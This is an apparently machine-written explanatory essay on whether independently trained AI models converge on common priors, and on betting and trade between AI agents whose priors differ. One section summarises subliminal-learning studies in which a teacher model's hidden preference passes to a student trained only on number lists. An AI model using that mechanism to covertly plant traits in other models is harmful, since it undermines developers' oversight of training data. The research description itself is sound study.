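A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*. Other researchers have studied whether different networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks get larger, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. If the probabilities that models assign also converged, separately trained models would be moving towards a common prior.

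Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways that size alone inflates the usual similarity scores. Longer lists of numbers look more alike even when they are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours networks with many layers. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs to measure how much similarity arises by chance, then corrected the scores for it. After the correction, the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours were.

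Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such tests disagree because they use different criteria for when two representations match. They report that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet.

Some of the similarity does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.86 between untrained networks and only 0.61 between trained ones, so training made them less alike. The size effect that Gröger and colleagues describe could explain part of the higher figure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that words on related topics clustered together in three of four models, while true synonyms did so in only one. We would expect this if the models had mainly learned which words tend to appear together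 in similar text.

Two models could agree fully about neighbours and still have different priors. For example, both might place "recall" next to "defect" but give very different probabilities that a particular car will be recalled.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train one model on the output of another, which could bring the models' beliefs closer together in ways nobody intended. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated a case of this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then often names the cat as its favourite animal.

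Cloud and colleagues saw this when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones. Their explanation was that models with the same initial parameters respond similarly to training, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also becomes more like the teacher in other ways.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this by varying what teacher and student had in common. They counted a student as having picked up its teacher's preference for an animal if it gave that animal a higher probability than any student did in a control group whose teachers had no such preference.

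| Model family | What teacher and student share | Students that picked up the preference | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | initial parameters, not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia | data order, not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia | neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo | everything | 86% | 9.6 points |
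| OLMo | initial parameters, not training corpus | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo | training corpus, not initial parameters | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo | neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

The effect was by far the strongest within a single model, but in every row it occurred much more often than expected by chance. It appeared in 14 per cent of students even between the Pythia and OLMo families. Shared initial parameters therefore help but are not necessary. Among the OLMo models, a shared training corpus helped at least as much as shared initial parameters.

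Related models fall in between. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason. Internal signals for a trait in one version helped predict the other's output, although less when that output was only numbers. They did not help between different model families.

Researchers still dispute how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that restricts how the parameters can change. They found that it disappeared when all parameters could change freely, and usually also when the student was tested with different instructions from those used in training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues agree that restrictions make it stronger. With about 26,000 examples, the most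 restricted student named the cat 87 per cent of the time and the unrestricted one 3 per cent. But unrestricted students also picked up the preference when trained on far more examples, and Tang and colleagues observed subliminal learning without LoRA too.

These experiments are relevant to concordance as well as similarity. The same list of numbers can change one student's preferences a great deal and barely affect another's, so what a model learns from its training data depends on what the model was like beforehand. We might therefore expect two companies' models to learn different things from the same article. But the experiments measured preferences, such as a favourite animal, rather than probabilities, and they did not test whether a teacher's forecasts also passed to the student.

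### Preference training and the effective number of forecasters

Preference optimization, a common part of post-training, teaches a model to give the kind of answer that people prefer. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, studied how it affects the correlation between models' errors. Their agents chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and in some experiments traded on the answers in a simulated market.

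When the agents answered independently, the errors of two agents running the same model correlated at 0.68 on average, compared with 0.40 for two agents running models from different families. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM families and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Testing on misconceptions probably raises both correlations, because similar training texts will contain the same false claims.

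To show what such correlations cost, Begin and colleagues compute an *effective number of forecasters*. If $N$ forecasters make errors of the same typical size $\sigma$, and every pair has error correlation $\rho$, then the variance of their average error is $\sigma^2 (1 + (N-1)\rho)/N$. Independent forecasters would achieve the same variance with only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

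members. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.40 about 2.2. More agents hardly help, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is about 1.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. In the simulated markets, accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 per cent whether there were 5 agents or 40. A single agent working alone scored 70 per cent.

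The formula is only as reliable as the correlation put into it. It would make the three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* worth 1.2 forecasters (Spiro's own figure is 1.3). But three forecasters who guess independently at random would be worth only 1.1 on the same definition of error. This is because the formula counts the uncertainty of the event itself, which averaging cannot remove, as a lack of independence.

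The main experiment compares models before and after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the Tulu 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, the error correlation between agents rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Accuracy also rose, from 64 to 67 per cent in the smaller model and from 68 to 78 per cent in the larger. A further stage of training on tasks with checkable answers, tested only on the smaller model, raised the correlation to 0.83, an increase within the margin of error. In a pair of models from Princeton that differed only in the DPO step, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the model without DPO was right only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

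In each of these comparisons, all the agents ran the same model. Their priors were identical before DPO and identical after it, so the rise cannot mean that their priors moved closer together. Agents that run one model and answer independently differ only by the chance involved in sampling an answer. If $w$ is the model's probability of answering a given question wrongly, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$ over all questions, their error correlation is

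$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}(1 - \bar{w})}.$$

The correlation measures how consistently a model repeats its own answers. It is 0 for a model that is wrong 30 per cent of the time on every question, and 1 for a model that is always wrong on 30 per cent of the questions and always right on the rest. Fortuna and Bertalanič confirm this interpretation for Fermi questions, where the errors of agents running one model were almost uncorrelated once the question was fixed.

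Other results from Begin and colleagues fit this reading. Making the sampling more random lowered the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.85 to 0.54, with the same parameters and little change in accuracy. Telling ten agents to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44, close to the figure for different model families.

So the experiment shows that preference training makes a model more consistent, but not that it makes different developers' models more alike. Training could even make them less alike. Suppose that model A answers correctly 70 per cent of the time on half of a set of questions and model B 30 per cent, and that these rates are reversed on the other half. The errors of two agents running A then have a correlation of 0.16, and those of an agent running A and an agent running B have a correlation of −0.16.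 If training makes each model always give the answer it previously favoured, these correlations become 1 and −1. To find out whether training makes real models more or less alike, researchers would need to measure the error correlation between different developers' models before and after preference training.

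## Whether more evidence removes a difference in priors

Once deployed, two models read much of the same news and market data, even if training left them with different priors. Enough shared evidence brings their beliefs together on some questions but not on others. Where it does, the difference in priors matters only for a while.

### Two views of a coin

Suppose A and B watch the same coin, whose bias neither knows. A considers every bias equally likely, and B strongly expects heads. Statisticians write these priors as Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,1). After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, an agent with a Beta($a$,$b$) prior gives the next toss a probability of heads of

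$$\frac{a + h}{a + b + n}.$$

| Tosses seen | Heads | A's estimate | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

B's prior has the same effect on B's estimate as eleven extra tosses, ten heads and one tail. It therefore outweighs two real tosses but not a hundred.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two agents' probabilities for an endless sequence of observations of any kind. After both have seen the first $n$ observations, let $d_n$ be the largest difference between their probabilities for any event $E$ in the rest of the sequence:

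$$d_n = \sup_E \, |P(E \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) - Q(E \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)|.$$

If the agents give zero probability to the same events, both are certain from the start that $d_n$ will shrink to zero. Parmigiani (2012) says informally in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree if they have enough common data.

"Any event" includes events about the distant future, and agreement on those takes longer. After the 100 tosses, A and B are only 4 points apart on the next toss. But A puts the chance that heads will make up more than 52 per cent of all later tosses at 34 per cent, and B puts it at 67 per cent, so they could still bet on that. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, simulates two agents who start further apart, at 11 and 89 per cent for heads. After 600 tosses of a coin that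 lands heads 65 per cent of the time, they are about one point apart on the next toss, but $d_n$ is still 0.23. In examples like these, halving $d_n$ takes roughly four times as many tosses.

### What the agents must already agree on

The condition about zero probabilities matters. In another of QuantEcon's examples, one agent considers every bias of a coin towards heads equally likely, and the other assigns zero probability to biases of 50 per cent or more. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the second agent's estimate will rise towards 50 per cent but never pass it.

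Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, prove the theorem using bets. Suppose A is certain that a coin is fair and B is certain that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. On each toss, A pays B $9 for heads and B pays A $11 for tails. Each expects to gain $1 per toss. Over an endless series of tosses, each is certain of gaining $1 per toss on average, which the other considers impossible. They show how to build such a series of bets from any disagreement that keeps returning at above some fixed size. So if two agents disagree for ever, they must have disagreed at the start about what was possible.

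In this example, A and B both consider every finite run of heads and tails possible, and they still violate the condition. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that the condition is much stronger than it looks. We can picture a prior as a tree, with a probability at every fork for what comes next. The laws of probability don't require the probabilities at later forks to depend on what happened at earlier ones. The coin agents learn because their priors connect the tosses, so that each head makes another more likely. If two agents instead treated each quarter's car shipments as unrelated to earlier ones, they would learn nothing from past quarters and could disagree forever. The condition can't be relaxed much either, since *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) describes it as essentially necessary for the agents' beliefs to merge.

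Agents who will eventually agree can move apart first. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give an example that we can turn into a contract. Agent A gives event G a probability of 10 per cent, and agent B gives it 90 per cent. Both will also see the toss of a fair coin that is independent of G. The contract pays $1 if G happens and the coin lands heads, or if G doesn't happen and the coin lands tails. Before the toss, both agents value the contract at 50 cents. If the coin lands heads, A values it at 10 cents and B at 90 cents. Both updated correctly on the same toss, and now they want to trade.

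### Evidence whose meaning is uncertain

Suppose A's prior probability that a supplier is financially sound is 1/3 and B's is 2/3, so their odds are 1:2 and 2:1. Their beliefs are concordant, since both know that a favourable report is three times as likely if the supplier is sound, and an unfavourable one three times as likely if it is not. Once they have seen ten more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, each agent's odds have grown by a factor of $3^{10}$, or 59,049. B's odds are still four times A's, but both probabilities are above 99.99 per cent, so the evidence has nearly removed their disagreement about the supplier.

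Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that it can take very little to upset this. To put numbers on their example, suppose A expects 76 per cent of reports to be favourable if the supplier is sound and 24 per cent if it is not, while B expects 74 and 26 per cent. Each is 99 per cent sure that its own figures are right to within half a percentage point, and gives the other 1 per cent to the possibility that the reports are uninformative, in which case any share of favourable reports is equally likely. Both then read the same endless series of reports.

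| Long-run share of favourable reports | A's probability that the supplier is sound | B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | almost 1 | 2/3 |
| 74% | 1/3 | almost 1 |
| 26% | 1/3 | almost 0 |
| 24% | almost 0 | 2/3 |
| well away from all of these | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the share settles at 76 per cent, as A expected, A becomes almost certain. B thought that informative reports would almost never produce that share, so it concludes that the reports are uninformative and returns to its prior. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive traces at three sites would look like proof, but traces everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty.

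The agents end up at least 33 points apart whatever the reports show. Before reading any reports, each is nearly certain that it will learn the truth and the other will not. They may also seem to be reaching agreement for a long time, because it takes a very large number of reports to reveal a two-point difference in what they expect.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because A and B do come to agree about the share of future reports that will be favourable. They still disagree about whether the supplier is sound, and the reports alone can't settle that. They would have no reason to bet on the next report, but they might well bet on whether the supplier will go bankrupt.

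The prospect of shared evidence can also change when agents trade. In another example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a buyer thinks an asset has a 2/3 chance of paying $1, its owner thinks the chance is 1/3, and the buyer names the price. If they agree on how to read the coming reports, the buyer pays 33 cents immediately and expects to gain about 33 cents. If they are slightly uncertain in the way just described, the buyer prefers to wait, because it expects to learn whether the asset will pay while the owner learns nothing and still sells for 33 cents. The buyer sees a 2/3 chance of gaining 67 cents this way, so its expected gain from waiting is about 44 cents.

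How much of this carries over to real agents depends on how they treat surprises. A and B are unusually rigid, since a miss of two points is enough to make either of them discard all the evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider agents who find a share less and less likely the further it is from what they expected. If that likelihood falls off as fast as in a bell curve, the lasting disagreement disappears as the uncertainty shrinks. If it falls only with the square of the distance, some disagreement remains. For two agents who start at 50 per cent and expect shares of $p_1$ and $p_2$ if the supplier is sound (and $1-p_1$ and $1-p_2$ if it is not), each expects a final gap of about

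$$\frac{x^{-2}}{x^{-2} + y^{-2}}, \quad \text{where } x = p_1 + p_2 - 1 \text{ and } y = |p_1 - p_2|.$$

The difference is less than a fifth of a percentage point when the expected shares are 76 and 74 per cent, but 20 points when they are 80 and 60 per cent. Two models that judge a news source's reliability almost alike will therefore probably end up close together, but models that judge it very differently may not.

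### Two explanations that fit every observation

Sometimes no amount of evidence of a given kind can separate two hypotheses, because both predict the same observations. Clifton argues in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021) that this is a particular problem when one agent tries to understand another.

Clifton's example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers the responder part of a dollar, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject low offers, perhaps because they dislike unfairness enough to give up money over it, or because they want a reputation for refusing so that they get better offers later.

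In the model, an offer below 40 cents is unfair. Accepting an unfair offer of $s$ costs the responder $F$ in resentment, and rejecting it brings an expected future gain of $I$. The responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if $s > F + I$. Clifton compares two explanations of the same responder's behavior.

| Explanation | $F$ | $I$ | Responder accepts in past games | Responder accepts in a one-off game |
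|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly fairness | 15 cents | 5 cents | above 20 cents | above 15 cents |
| Mainly reputation | 5 cents | 15 cents | above 20 cents | above 5 cents |

An observer of a million past games has seen the responder refuse every offer below 20 cents and accept every offer above it. Both explanations give those observations the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the observer's probabilities for the two explanations don't change.

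Now the observer becomes the proposer in a single game, and both players know it is the only one. The responder has no reputation to protect, so only $F$ counts. Suppose the proposer gives the reputation explanation a probability of 90 per cent. If it offers just over 5 cents, it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping 95 cents, which is worth 85.5 cents on average. If it offers just over 15 cents, the responder will accept under either explanation, and the proposer keeps 85 cents. So the proposer makes the lower offer. If the fairness explanation is true, the responder rejects it and both get nothing.

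A proposer that thought the two explanations were equally likely would value the low offer at only 47.5 cents. It would offer just over 15 cents, and the responder would accept.

Clifton admits choosing the prior to produce a bad outcome, and the proposer makes the low offer only if it is more than about 89 per cent sure of the wrong explanation. But a disagreement can last without such an extreme prior. If one onlooker gives the reputation explanation a probability of 90 per cent and another gives it 50 per cent, they will make the same predictions about every further game of the old kind, but they will stay 40 points apart on whether the responder would take 10 cents in a one-off game, and could bet on it.

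A single one-off offer of 10 cents would settle the matter. With AI agents, a developer could make that offer to a copy of the responder, although the copy might not believe that the game was the last. The decisive observation can be harder to get outside a laboratory. Clifton points out that agents sometimes deliberately hide their reasons, and a responder that wants a reputation for toughness has good reason to appear to simply hate unfairness. The same difficulty arises when one side has to guess whether the other's threat is a bluff.

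### Which beliefs should converge

These results concern agents that update by Bayes' rule, which language models follow only roughly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models often started with skewed expectations about coins but updated in a broadly Bayesian way after enough flips. Most of the remaining error came from their priors. *BayesBench* (2026) compared models over 100 flips with an ideal agent using the same Beta(1,1) prior as A in the first example. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1. A small model and a large one could therefore disagree after the same 100 flips even if they started with the same estimate.

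Models trained on largely the same public text should agree most about things that happen often and are reliably recorded, such as how many flights from a large airport leave late. But thousands of articles about one event are still evidence about only one event, so a large amount of text can contain few useful observations. Ten years of quarterly results, for example, give only 40 observations of whether a carmaker met its forecasts. If it met them half the time, agents with the two coin priors would still be 9 points apart. In Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison of random seeds, the runs agreed closely on common words and much less on rare ones, which fits this pattern.

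Rare events leave few past cases to learn from, so estimates of their probability depend mostly on the prior. If workers at the car plant have gone on strike in one of the last two pay disputes, the same two agents would put the chance of a strike in the next one at 50 and 85 per cent. For something new, such as a tariff that no government has tried before, there are no past cases to count. Each model's estimate then depends on which earlier events it treats as similar enough to learn from, and two models given the same history can differ on this.

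We have even less reason to expect models to agree about what other agents intend. Public text records what companies and governments did and said, and several motives usually fit that record. Two models could agree on how many cars the plant builds in a normal quarter and still bet against each other on this quarter's output, because they disagree about whether the union intends to carry out its threat to strike.

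## Bets and trade between agents whose priors differ

Two models that disagree about whether a union is bluffing may want to bet on it. More generally, when there are finitely many states, risk-neutral agents without a common prior can always find a bet where it is common knowledge that they all expect to gain. This is the converse of the no-trade theorem, which rules out such bets when the agents have a common prior.

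Suppose model A assigns an event a probability of 0.7, model B assigns it 0.4, and neither has private information. B sells A a contract for 55 cents, which pays a dollar if the event happens. Each model's expected gain, calculated from its own probability, is 15 cents.

A broker could also profit from this disagreement by buying the contract from B for 45 cents and selling it to A for 65. Each model would still expect to gain 5 cents, but together they would lose 20 cents to the broker whatever happened. A company that owned both models would be as easy to exploit as one that owned a single model with incoherent probabilities.

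Morris proved the converse in his 1991 thesis but attached little importance to it, and he put it in an appendix when he published the work in 1994. Yossi Feinberg discovered it independently, and Dov Samet published a geometric proof in 1998. Morris also credits Nau and McCardle, whose 1990 work implicitly contained the result. They studied players whose behavior gives an outside observer no sure profit.

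### From separate priors to a bet

Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, points out that the earlier proofs all rest on the observation that an agent's possible priors form a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. To see why, treat each posterior the agent might have as a point, with one coordinate for the probability of each state. The agent's prior is a weighted average of these points, and the weights are its earlier probabilities of receiving each piece of evidence. Any weights would lead to the same posteriors, so every weighted average is a possible prior.

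Call these sets $P_A$ and $P_B$. A common prior is a point that belongs to both. If there is none, a flat surface separates the two sets, which means that there are payments $f$, one for each state, and a number $c$ such that

$$f \cdot p \;>\; c \;>\; f \cdot q \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in } P_A \text{ and } q \text{ in } P_B.$$

Here $f \cdot p$ is the expected value of the payments under $p$. If B pays A the amount $f - c$ in each state, A expects to gain no matter what it has learned, because all its posteriors are in $P_A$. B expects to gain for the same reason. Both expect to gain in every state, so this is common knowledge. If the sets share a point, A's and B's average gains under that prior would both have to be positive. Their gains add up to zero, so no such bet is possible. In the example with no private information, each set is a single point, and any price between 40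 and 70 cents separates them.

Aumann's four-state example can illustrate a possible bet between agents with private information. A learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4} and considers the two remaining states equally likely. B learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}, but after learning {1, 2, 3}, B now gives state 1 a probability of 40 per cent and states 2 and 3 a probability of 30 per cent each. No common prior fits both agents. The following bet gives each of them an expected gain of 50 cents, whatever they have learned.

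| State | A receives from B |
|---|---|
| 1 | −$12.50 |
| 2 | $13.50 |
| 3 | $1.50 |
| 4 | −$0.50 |

An ordinary contract on event E, which pays a dollar in states 1 and 4, would not work at any price. A always values it at 50 cents. B values it at 40 cents after {1, 2, 3} and at a dollar after {4}, so there is no price at which B would always sell to A or always buy from A. AI agents that can trade only the yes-or-no contracts listed on an exchange may therefore have different priors and still find no bet for which it is common knowledge that both expect to gain.

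Samet also gives a test for a common prior that involves no bets. One chain starts with B's probability for E, followed by A's expectation of that probability, then B's expectation of A's expectation, and so on. A second chain starts with A's probability and alternates in the same way. The agents have a common prior exactly when, for every event, both chains settle at the same number. With Aumann's original posteriors, both chains for E settle at 50 per cent. With B's altered posteriors, the chain that starts with A's probability still settles at 50 per cent, but the one that starts with B's settles at about 54 per cent.

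The theorem as stated covers finitely many states. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) extends Morris's version to infinite settings. Morris's version requires the common prior to give every possible posterior a positive probability.

### How much the agents can expect to gain

If the models' probabilities had been 0.51 and 0.50, a bet would still exist, but hardly one worth making. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, turns this into a theorem by measuring how far a set of agents is from having a common prior. For $n$ agents, choose a prior $x_i$ from each agent's set of possible priors, and any single distribution $p$, so that the $x_i$ are as close to $p$ as possible. The prior distance is the average remaining gap:

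$$\delta = \frac{1}{n} \min \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - p \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert x_i - p \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences in probability over all the states. Model A gives the event and its opposite 0.7 and 0.3, and model B gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The differences are 0.3 and 0.3, so the smallest possible total is 0.6, and half of that gives a prior distance of 0.3.

Hellman proves that if an agent's best and worst outcomes from a bet are at most $S$ dollars apart, it cannot be common knowledge that every agent expects to gain more than $\delta S / 2$. For any contract between A and B with one dollar at stake, this limit is 15 cents. Both expect to gain that much from the one-dollar contract at a price of 55 cents. At 60 cents, B expects to gain 20 cents, but A expects only 10.

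Small differences in priors therefore permit only small expected gains relative to the stake. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.50, the agents cannot both expect to gain more than half a cent per dollar at stake, so a one-cent fee on each side of a $1 bet would end the trade. For both to expect a gain of $1, the best and worst outcomes would have to be $200 apart. If the distance between their priors were one in a billion, the outcomes would have to be $100 million apart for each agent to expect a gain of even five cents.

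The agreement theorem also weakens gradually. If two agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities can differ by at most $\delta$.

More private information can reduce the prior distance but never increase it, because it adds to the posteriors an agent might have and so enlarges its set of possible priors. In the four-state example, the distance is 1/26, but it would be zero if B could also tell state 1 from states 2 and 3. Public news can increase the distance. Suppose two models agree on everything, including a 1 per cent chance of a strike, except the probability that a strike would make a carmaker miss its target, which is 90 per cent for one model and 10 per cent for the other. Their prior distance is only 0.008, but it rises to 0.8 once a strike is announced. If they then trade a contract that pays one dollar if the carmaker misses its target, at a price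 of 50 cents, each has an expected gain of 40 cents.

### When different priors lead to trade

In the converse theorem, agents can write any contract they like. In the 1994 paper, Morris asked which differences in priors lead to trade when the agents' opportunities are more limited, assuming they have already made the bets they want on the events themselves. Before signals arrive, ruling out trade requires concordant beliefs. Once each agent has seen its own signal, it requires something weaker. If the signals have become public, the condition is weaker still. It applies only to the agents' beliefs about the events given all the signals, which must look as though they came from concordant beliefs.

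A contract that depends on agents' reports of what they saw must also give them an incentive to report honestly, which is why Alice and Bob could not bet when she was underconfident in her signal. Morris shows more generally that they will not bet if Alice's probability after each signal lies between Bob's prior and the probability Bob would have after seeing the same signal.

In a simpler market, with one contract at a fixed price, the mere possibility of private information can stop a bet. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, considers two agents who have different priors for an event and each receive a private signal $s$ between 0 and 1. The signal has density $2s$ if the event will happen and $2(1-s)$ if it will not, so high signals are evidence for the event and low signals are evidence against it. Both agents know this setup and each other's priors, and the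 bet goes ahead only if both accept.

Suppose the buyer accepts if its signal is at least $s_1$, and the seller accepts if its signal is at most $s_2$. At these cut-offs each must be just willing to bet, given what the other's acceptance reveals. Combining the two conditions gives the ratio of the buyer's prior odds $O_1$ to the seller's prior odds $O_2$:

$$\frac{O_1}{O_2} = \frac{1 + s_1}{s_1} \times \frac{2 - s_2}{1 - s_2}.$$

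Neither factor can be less than 2, so the agents bet only if the buyer's prior odds are more than four times the seller's. A's odds are 7:3 and B's are 2:3, a ratio of 3.5. With these signals, the two models that would otherwise trade at 55 cents would not trade at any price.

Without private information, agents with priors of 75 and 25 per cent would trade at any price between 25 and 75 cents. If they have private information and both receive the uninformative signal of 1/2, the buyer will pay at most 50 cents and the seller will accept no less, so they can trade only at 50 cents. More generally, if the signals vary smoothly enough, each agent has a highest price at which it will buy and a lowest price at which it will sell, and it will do neither at prices in between.

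When there are only a few possible signals, a better price can make an agent less willing to trade. In Morris's example, the buyer's prior that a contract will pay $1 is 5/6 and the seller's is 1/2, and each gets a good or bad signal that is right two times in three. At 67 cents, both agree to trade whichever signal they got. At 66 cents, a seller with a good signal refuses, so a seller who accepts must have a bad one. A buyer who also has a bad signal then values the contract at only 56 cents and refuses to buy. An AI agent that buys whenever the price is below its own estimate would mistakenly buy at 66 cents.

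*Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds that when agents can choose from a rich set of contracts, zero-sum trade depends on their disagreements and not on their private information. The four-state bet is consistent with this, since each agent expects the same gain whatever private information it has.

Agents may also buy something because they expect to resell it to someone with a different prior, a kind of speculation that Harrison and Kreps described in 1978. Suppose many traders of two types, A and B, value a contract at 50 cents, and all expect a report that is equally likely to be good or bad. Type A would value the contract at 80 cents after a good report and 20 after a bad one. Type B thinks the report is uninformative and would stay at 50. The A traders would therefore bid the price up to 80 cents after a good report, and the B traders would keep it at 50 after a bad one. Today's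 price is the average of the two, 65 cents, although every trader thinks the contract is worth only 50 if held to the end. The price can stay at 65 only if nobody can bet against the contract, since anyone who could would sell at that price.

### When someone may know the answer

Some private information rules out trade based on commonly known differences in valuation, whatever the agents' priors are. If it is common knowledge that one agent always knows what a contract is worth, nobody else should trade with it. Galanis shows that such trade can be ruled out even when the agent knows much less. Suppose an expert can tell when an oil well is dry, and therefore worthless, but otherwise can only estimate its value. If the expert's valuation were common knowledge, it would have to be the same in every state. But the expert values a dry well differently, so the expert and a buyer cannot have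 different valuations that are common knowledge.

Galanis shows that, for a contract that pays a different amount in each state, no set of priors leads to commonly known trade if and only if the contract meets a condition called *threshold verifiability*. The condition holds when there is some value $x$ and some agent that would know in one state that the contract is worth less than $x$, and in another that it is worth more. Galanis suggests that catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a particular disaster happens, can be sold only because nobody can foresee a hurricane with certainty.

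The result depends on a narrow definition of trade that requires each agent's exact valuation to be common knowledge. Suppose a contract will pay $10, $30, $40 or $100, and B learns only whether it will pay one of the two lower amounts or one of the two higher ones. B values it at $20 in the first case and, because it thinks $100 is unlikely, at $46 in the second. A has no private information and values it at $80. The contract is threshold verifiable, yet at $60 A wants to buy and B wants to sell in either case, so their willingness to trade is common knowledge even though B's valuation is not.

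Conversation can also remove the protection. In another of Galanis's examples, one agent would know if a security was going to pay its maximum of 5. When that agent announces a lower valuation, the other rules out that payment. The remaining states are those of Galanis's earlier example, where one agent values the security at −1/3 and the other at +1/3, and they can disagree for ever.

### Whether such bets are good

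At 55 cents, A and B each expect to gain 15 cents, but whatever one wins the other loses. Economists usually count a trade as an improvement if everyone involved prefers it given their own beliefs. Critics call the agreement between A and B *spurious unanimity*, since A and B both want the trade only because their beliefs about the facts differ.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a stricter test in 2014, which they called no-betting Pareto dominance. Everyone involved must prefer the trade by their own beliefs, and there must also be a single probability distribution under which all of them would gain. Two agents who swap risks as insurance pass the test. A and B fail it, because at any shared probability $q$, A's expected gain is $q - 0.55$ and B's is $0.55 - q$, so they can't both gain. A bet that fails the test does not count as an improvement, but that is no reason to ban it,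 since both parties would object.

In the same year, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong published a criterion that classifies an outcome as inefficient if it is inefficient under every probability in the range spanned by the parties' own beliefs. A costless bet between risk-neutral agents passes, because it only moves money between them. The broker's version fails, because A and B together lose 20 cents whatever the probability is. Risk aversion can also make a bet fail. In an earlier example, two agents with logarithmic utility and $10 each bet until one had $12.50 and the other $7.50 if the event happened, or $8.33 and $11.67 if it did not. Their total utility is the logarithm of the product of their amounts. The bet lowers it either way, because the product falls from 100 to about 94 if the event happens and about 97 if it does not.

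*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) uses its own welfare criterion to compare whole market structures and describes circumstances in which borrowing limits or transaction costs are desirable.

One argument for allowing such bets is that if we let people act on their own tastes, it is not obvious why we should stop them from acting on their own probabilities, especially if more than one prior can be rational, as Savage's theory suggests. A regulator that overrides them also needs a reason to think it knows better. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong partly avoid this problem by using only the parties' own range of beliefs, but they still overrule a choice both parties made.

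Bets also produce prices, which inform people who are not betting. Galanis considers it a drawback of the no-trade result that, without trade, a price may stay far from the true value. But two agents can produce a forecast without betting against each other. Under a *market scoring rule*, a sponsor who wants the forecast pays each agent according to how much its forecast improves on the previous one. With a quadratic rule, if the current forecast is 0.4 and A changes it to 0.7, A receives 27 cents if the event happens and pays 33 cents if it does not. Since A's own probability is 0.7, it expects to gain 9 cents. Across a series of forecasts, the intermediate payments cancel, so a sponsor who starts at 0.5 pays at most 25 cents in total for the final forecast.

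The argument from respect is weaker for AI agents than for people, because the beliefs behind a bet may not be the customer's. Two customers with no opinion about car shipments could hand their money to agents that disagree only because of their random seeds. The agents' bets would then move money between the customers roughly at random, and the exchange would collect a fee each time. The argument is stronger if the customers chose their agents because they trust how each one reads the evidence. Either way, each customer would need to know that part of the expected profit comes from a disagreement between models, and that the other customer's agent also promises a profit on the same bet.

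## Whether language models draw the inferences the theorem requires

Two customers' agents can also bet against each other when they have the same prior. The agents in the five-signal example did so because neither followed the reasoning far enough. A common prior prevents such trade only if each agent works out what the other's willingness to trade implies. Researchers have begun to test whether language models do this.

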